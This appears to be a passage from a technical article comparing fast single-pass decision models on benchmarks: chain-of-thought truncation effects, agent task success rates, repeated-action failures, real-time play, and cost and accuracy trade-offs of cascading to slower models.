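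### What a little thinking does

Chen and colleagues also measured how much written reasoning adds. Four open models wrote a chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens for each question. The researchers then cut off the same chain at 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, closed it, and read the probabilities of the option letters.

With the full 2,048 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, past Jev's. But its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430, and its average confidence rose from 81% to 97%, far more than its accuracy. This is probably because a model that has just written "so the answer is B" will name B with near certainty, even if its argument was weak, so its probabilities no longer show the doubt they would have shown in a single pass.

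A short chain can be worse than none. With 128 thinking tokens, Gemma-4-26B lost 4.6 points, and DiffusionGemma, a model that produces text in blocks, fell from 69.7% to 56.3%. Almost all of this loss comes from the thinking mode rather than the 128 tokens. DiffusionGemma lost just as much when its prompt switched thinking on but left the chain empty, apparently because it tended to continue reasoning instead of answering. Qwen3.8-27B lost 2.1 points with an empty chain. Experiments that erase a model's chain can therefore understate its single-pass ability by amounts that vary widely between models.

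### From single steps to whole tasks

An agent makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. To test models under these conditions, Chen and colleagues built closed loops in which software describes the current situation and history in text, lists the available actions, and carries out the one the model rates most probable. They measured success rates in 127 environments, including web shopping, household tasks, bug fixing, driving and games. They separately tested the models on single steps from recorded agent runs.

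| Model | Size | Single steps right | Single steps unanswered | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31B | 71.3% | 0.3% | 32.9% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega | 27B | 67.8% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 20B | 65.8% | 0.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | undisclosed | 69.1% | 0.1% | 22.9% |
| Jev 1.13 | undisclosed | 67.8% | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | undisclosed | 67.2% | 0.1% | 16.9% |
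| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 9B | 65.2% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 67.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 8B | 65.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| Decision-2.0-Sol | 2B | 46.4% | 24.7% | 3.1% |

Vega, Jev and Qwen3.5-9B all got 67.8% of the single steps right, yet Vega completed more than four times as many episodes as Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers' suggestion is that errors accumulate. If a task needs *n* correct decisions in a row, each is right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the attempt, the chance of success is

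$$P = p^n.$$

A model that is right on 95% of steps completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that is right on 99% completes it 82% of the time. Small differences in accuracy per step therefore become large differences in task success. Over ten steps, success rates of 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% correspond to 88%, 84% and 75% accuracy per step.

The three models may not be equally good at single steps. Vega and Jev left about one in seven recorded steps unanswered and got no credit for those, while Qwen3.5-9B answered every step. Vega and Jev got roughly 78% of the steps they answered right. The missing answers are probably due to inputs that were too long, since Jev accepts at most 32,000 tokens for the text and a question. Almost no answers are missing in the closed loops. The recorded steps also come mostly from different tasks than the episodes.

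The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because many mistakes can be undone. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on a 20-step task. If every mistake is fatal, it succeeds 12% of the time. If it detects and corrects four mistakes in five, only 2% of its steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and it succeeds 67% of the time. A model's ability to detect its mistakes can therefore matter more than its accuracy on single steps. This might be why gpt-oss-20b, which writes a short chain of thought before each decision, completed nearly five times as many episodes as Gemma-4-E4B, even though the two were equally accurate on single steps.

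The averages also depend on which environments the benchmark includes. Forty of them are versions of one puzzle game, Baba Is AI, in which the player wins by changing the rules, and Jev won about a tenth of its attempts at those. It solved 91% of 114 telecom support tickets, though each allowed up to 200 decisions. For those tickets, the software offered it 43 tools and prepared candidate values for every field. On simple web pages, it always clicked the right button or list entry but never succeeded in copying text from one field to another. A single-pass model may be able to complete a long task if the software around it keeps each decision simple.

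Size matters more in closed loops than on single questions. Microsoft-Decision-1, with 9 billion parameters, was the best small model at 12.4%, and no other model in the table with fewer than 10 billion reached 6%. *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in games that models play from screenshots. Three decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B made 22 to 33% of the possible progress in the BALROG set of games. None of the other 30 models, including decision models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, made more than 9.7% with thinking off.

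### Walking into the same wall

The Bonn study shows what these failures look like. Deußer and colleagues used five tasks for which a program could name a good action in every situation, even after the model had made mistakes:

- ALFWorld is a set of household chores in text form, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine.
- TextWorld games involve exploring rooms, finding objects and cooking.
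- In BabyAI-Text, the model follows instructions such as "go to the grey ball" on a grid.
- FrozenLake is a walk across slippery ice with holes in it, where a move can slip sideways.
- In Blackjack, the model decides whether to take another card.

The table shows the share of episodes completed, except for Blackjack, where it shows the share of decisions that were optimal. The last column shows the reference program's results.

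| Task | Gemma-4-E4B, 8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Jev | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 7% | 55% | 35% | 90% |
| TextWorld | 12% | 51% | 42% | 100% |
| BabyAI-Text | 5% | 17% | 21% | 100% |
| FrozenLake | 4% | 9% | 13% | 75% |
| Blackjack | 78% | 85% | 90% | 100% |

In ALFWorld, 45% of Jev's steps repeated one of the previous two steps and got the same result. It once took the same useless action 46 times in a row, although its input listed every attempt. In BabyAI-Text, 96% of its forward moves after the first step ran into something. It chose the reference program's action 52% of the time on the first step of a mission, but only 7% of the time from the seventh step on. Errors like these are not independent, contrary to the formula's assumption, because once the model gets stuck, it stays stuck.

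Better instructions helped only a little. With a published prompt that explains each action and warns against repeating one that changes nothing, Jev completed 26% of the BabyAI-Text missions, up from 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. It turned more often, but 94% of its forward moves still hit an obstacle. Jev seems to choose each action from the current situation and make little use of earlier results. Deußer and colleagues suggest that it learned from single decisions and advise having the surrounding software record the episode. For example, a program could remove an action from the list after it fails twice.

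Blackjack needs no such record, because all the relevant information is visible on the table. Jev's confidence is also informative in blackjack. When it gave an action a probability of at least 0.9, that action was optimal 99.9% of the time. On FrozenLake, however, its average confidence was nearly the same when it was right (0.70) as when it was wrong (0.69).

### When the world keeps moving

Most benchmarks pause the environment while the model decides. In System1-Arena's real-time mode, the environment keeps running for the model's typical response time, repeating the model's previous action, so the new decision applies to a situation that has already changed. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 10 metres while Jev answers and nearly 70 while Opus 5.5 answers.

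This seems to suit a fast model, provided its answers are right. Jev lost the Atari game Pong 0–21, the lowest possible score. It did better at driving through a roundabout, completing 70% of its attempts.

Faster decisions don't always help, even when the environment keeps changing. In real-time browser games, Lin and colleagues found no measurable loss of progress for decision models that took up to 1.1 seconds per decision. A developer should probably find out how quickly the situation changes before giving up accuracy to save half a second.

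### Handing doubtful cases to a slower model

In a cascade, a fast model answers first, and the software hands the case to a slower model if the fast one's confidence is below a threshold. If the fast model costs $c_{\text{fast}}$ per request, the slow one $c_{\text{slow}}$, and the software hands off a share *h*, the average cost is

$$C = c_{\text{fast}} + h\,c_{\text{slow}}.$$

At the prices in System1-Arena, using Jev and handing off 15% of cases to Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.052 + 0.15 × $10.38 = $1.61 per thousand requests, compared with $10.38 for Opus alone. The average wait is about two-thirds of a second, but a case that goes to Opus takes 2.6 seconds. Jev accounts for only 3% of the bill, so a fast model that needs fewer hand-offs would save much more than a cheaper one. The real bill may be higher, because Opus is likely to write more on difficult cases.

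Nobody has published this pair's accuracy on System1-Arena, but the models' individual scores limit how much a cascade could gain. Jev gets 27.4% of the questions wrong, so handing off 15% of them can't fix more than 55% of its errors, even if every handed-off answer was wrong and Opus corrected them all. If the software picked the 15% at random, accuracy would rise from 72.6% to 73.9%. If, more realistically, Jev would have got 40% of the handed-off questions right and Opus gets 65%, the total would be 76.4%. GPT-6 Sol scores 77.4% on its own for $2.83, so a cascade should also be compared with a mid-priced model that answers everything.

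The Bonn data show how many errors a threshold catches. The last column follows from the published accuracies if the software hands off Jev's least confident 20% of answers.

| Dataset | Jev's accuracy | Accuracy on the 80% kept | Errors handed off |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 95.5% | 99.5% | 91% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 91.8% | 96.7% | 68% |
| Banking77 (bank customers' requests) | 79.7% | 88.8% | 56% |
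| ANLI (whether a text supports a claim, with trick questions) | 73.9% | 80.0% | 39% |

The confidence threshold works best on tasks where Jev makes the fewest mistakes. On ANLI, which people wrote specifically to fool language models, most of Jev's wrong answers pass the threshold because Jev assigns them fairly high confidence.

Cascades can still do well in tests. Demir cites a study by Amir Rafe and Subasish Das in which a decision model that handed uncertain cases to a larger language model matched the larger model's accuracy at close to the cost of the decision model alone. StartLux's 4B model likewise kept most of the benefit of written reasoning in mathematics while selecting when to use it.

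Another arrangement is to run both models every time and accept an answer only if they agree. Demir tested this on CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 questions about US court opinions, in which a model has to pick what an earlier case decided from five candidates. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the correct candidate with a wrong one, so that a sixth option, "none of these", became correct. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong candidate on 18.4% of the questions. Accepting its answer only when Perplexity's decision model, pplx-decider, gave the same one reduced that to 9.4% and added about 1% to the cost. But people had to review 12.7% of the questions unnecessarily, up from 3.0%. By these figures, the check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 8% worse than an unnecessary review, and in a court filing it's surely far worse than that.

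In the remaining 9.4%, both models made the same mistake, so comparing their answers could not reveal it. A cascade also misses errors when the fast model is wrong with high confidence, as Jev often is after copying an error from an outdated summary. In a closed loop, the agent may also have acted on the mistake before a slower model processes the case.

### Choosing decisions for a single pass

A single pass suits decisions where the model can recognize the answer in its input. Moderation, retrieval and dialogue are good candidates, because even a 9B model scored within five points of Opus 5.5 on them. Forecasting and code are poor candidates, as are tasks that need a sequence of calculations, such as the competition problems on which StartLux's score nearly doubled when it wrote out its reasoning.

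Developers can often make a decision suitable for a single-pass model by working out the consequences of each option first. On FrozenLake, Deußer and colleagues asked Jev for the best move at 500 fixed positions, and it chose an optimal one 32% of the time. Explaining the strategy, including that it's worth moving away from the goal to avoid a hole, raised this to 37%. Listing the squares where each move could end up, with their probabilities, raised it to 62%. In positions where every good move led away from the goal, accuracy rose from 0% to 62%. Code can generate such a list whenever the rules are known.

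The caller must also be able to list the right answer. In Demir's test, when the correct case was missing from the list, Jev still picked a wrong one 30% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, did so 86% of the time. A "none of these" option is therefore worth including, although Jev also chose it for 26% of the questions where the correct case was listed.

Developers need labelled examples from the real task to set a threshold for hand-offs, and these examples can also improve yes/no answers. The Bonn team had Jev look for unfair clauses in online terms of service, at first with a probability cutoff of 0.5. Tuning the cutoff for each type of clause on 1,000 examples raised Jev's score, which missed clauses and false alarms both lower, from 0.50 to 0.75 out of 1.

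With enough examples, developers may be able to train a small model instead of using a commercial product. Demir trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 legal questions, which took 90 minutes on one workstation graphics card. Before training, the model scored 43.6% on the test with missing cases. After training only to match Jev's probabilities, it scored 63.8%, compared with Jev's 63.9%, and its probabilities were better calibrated than Jev's. After training on the correct answers instead, it scored 74.9%, higher than all four commercial decision models in the test and 3.5 points below Gemini 3.8 Flash.
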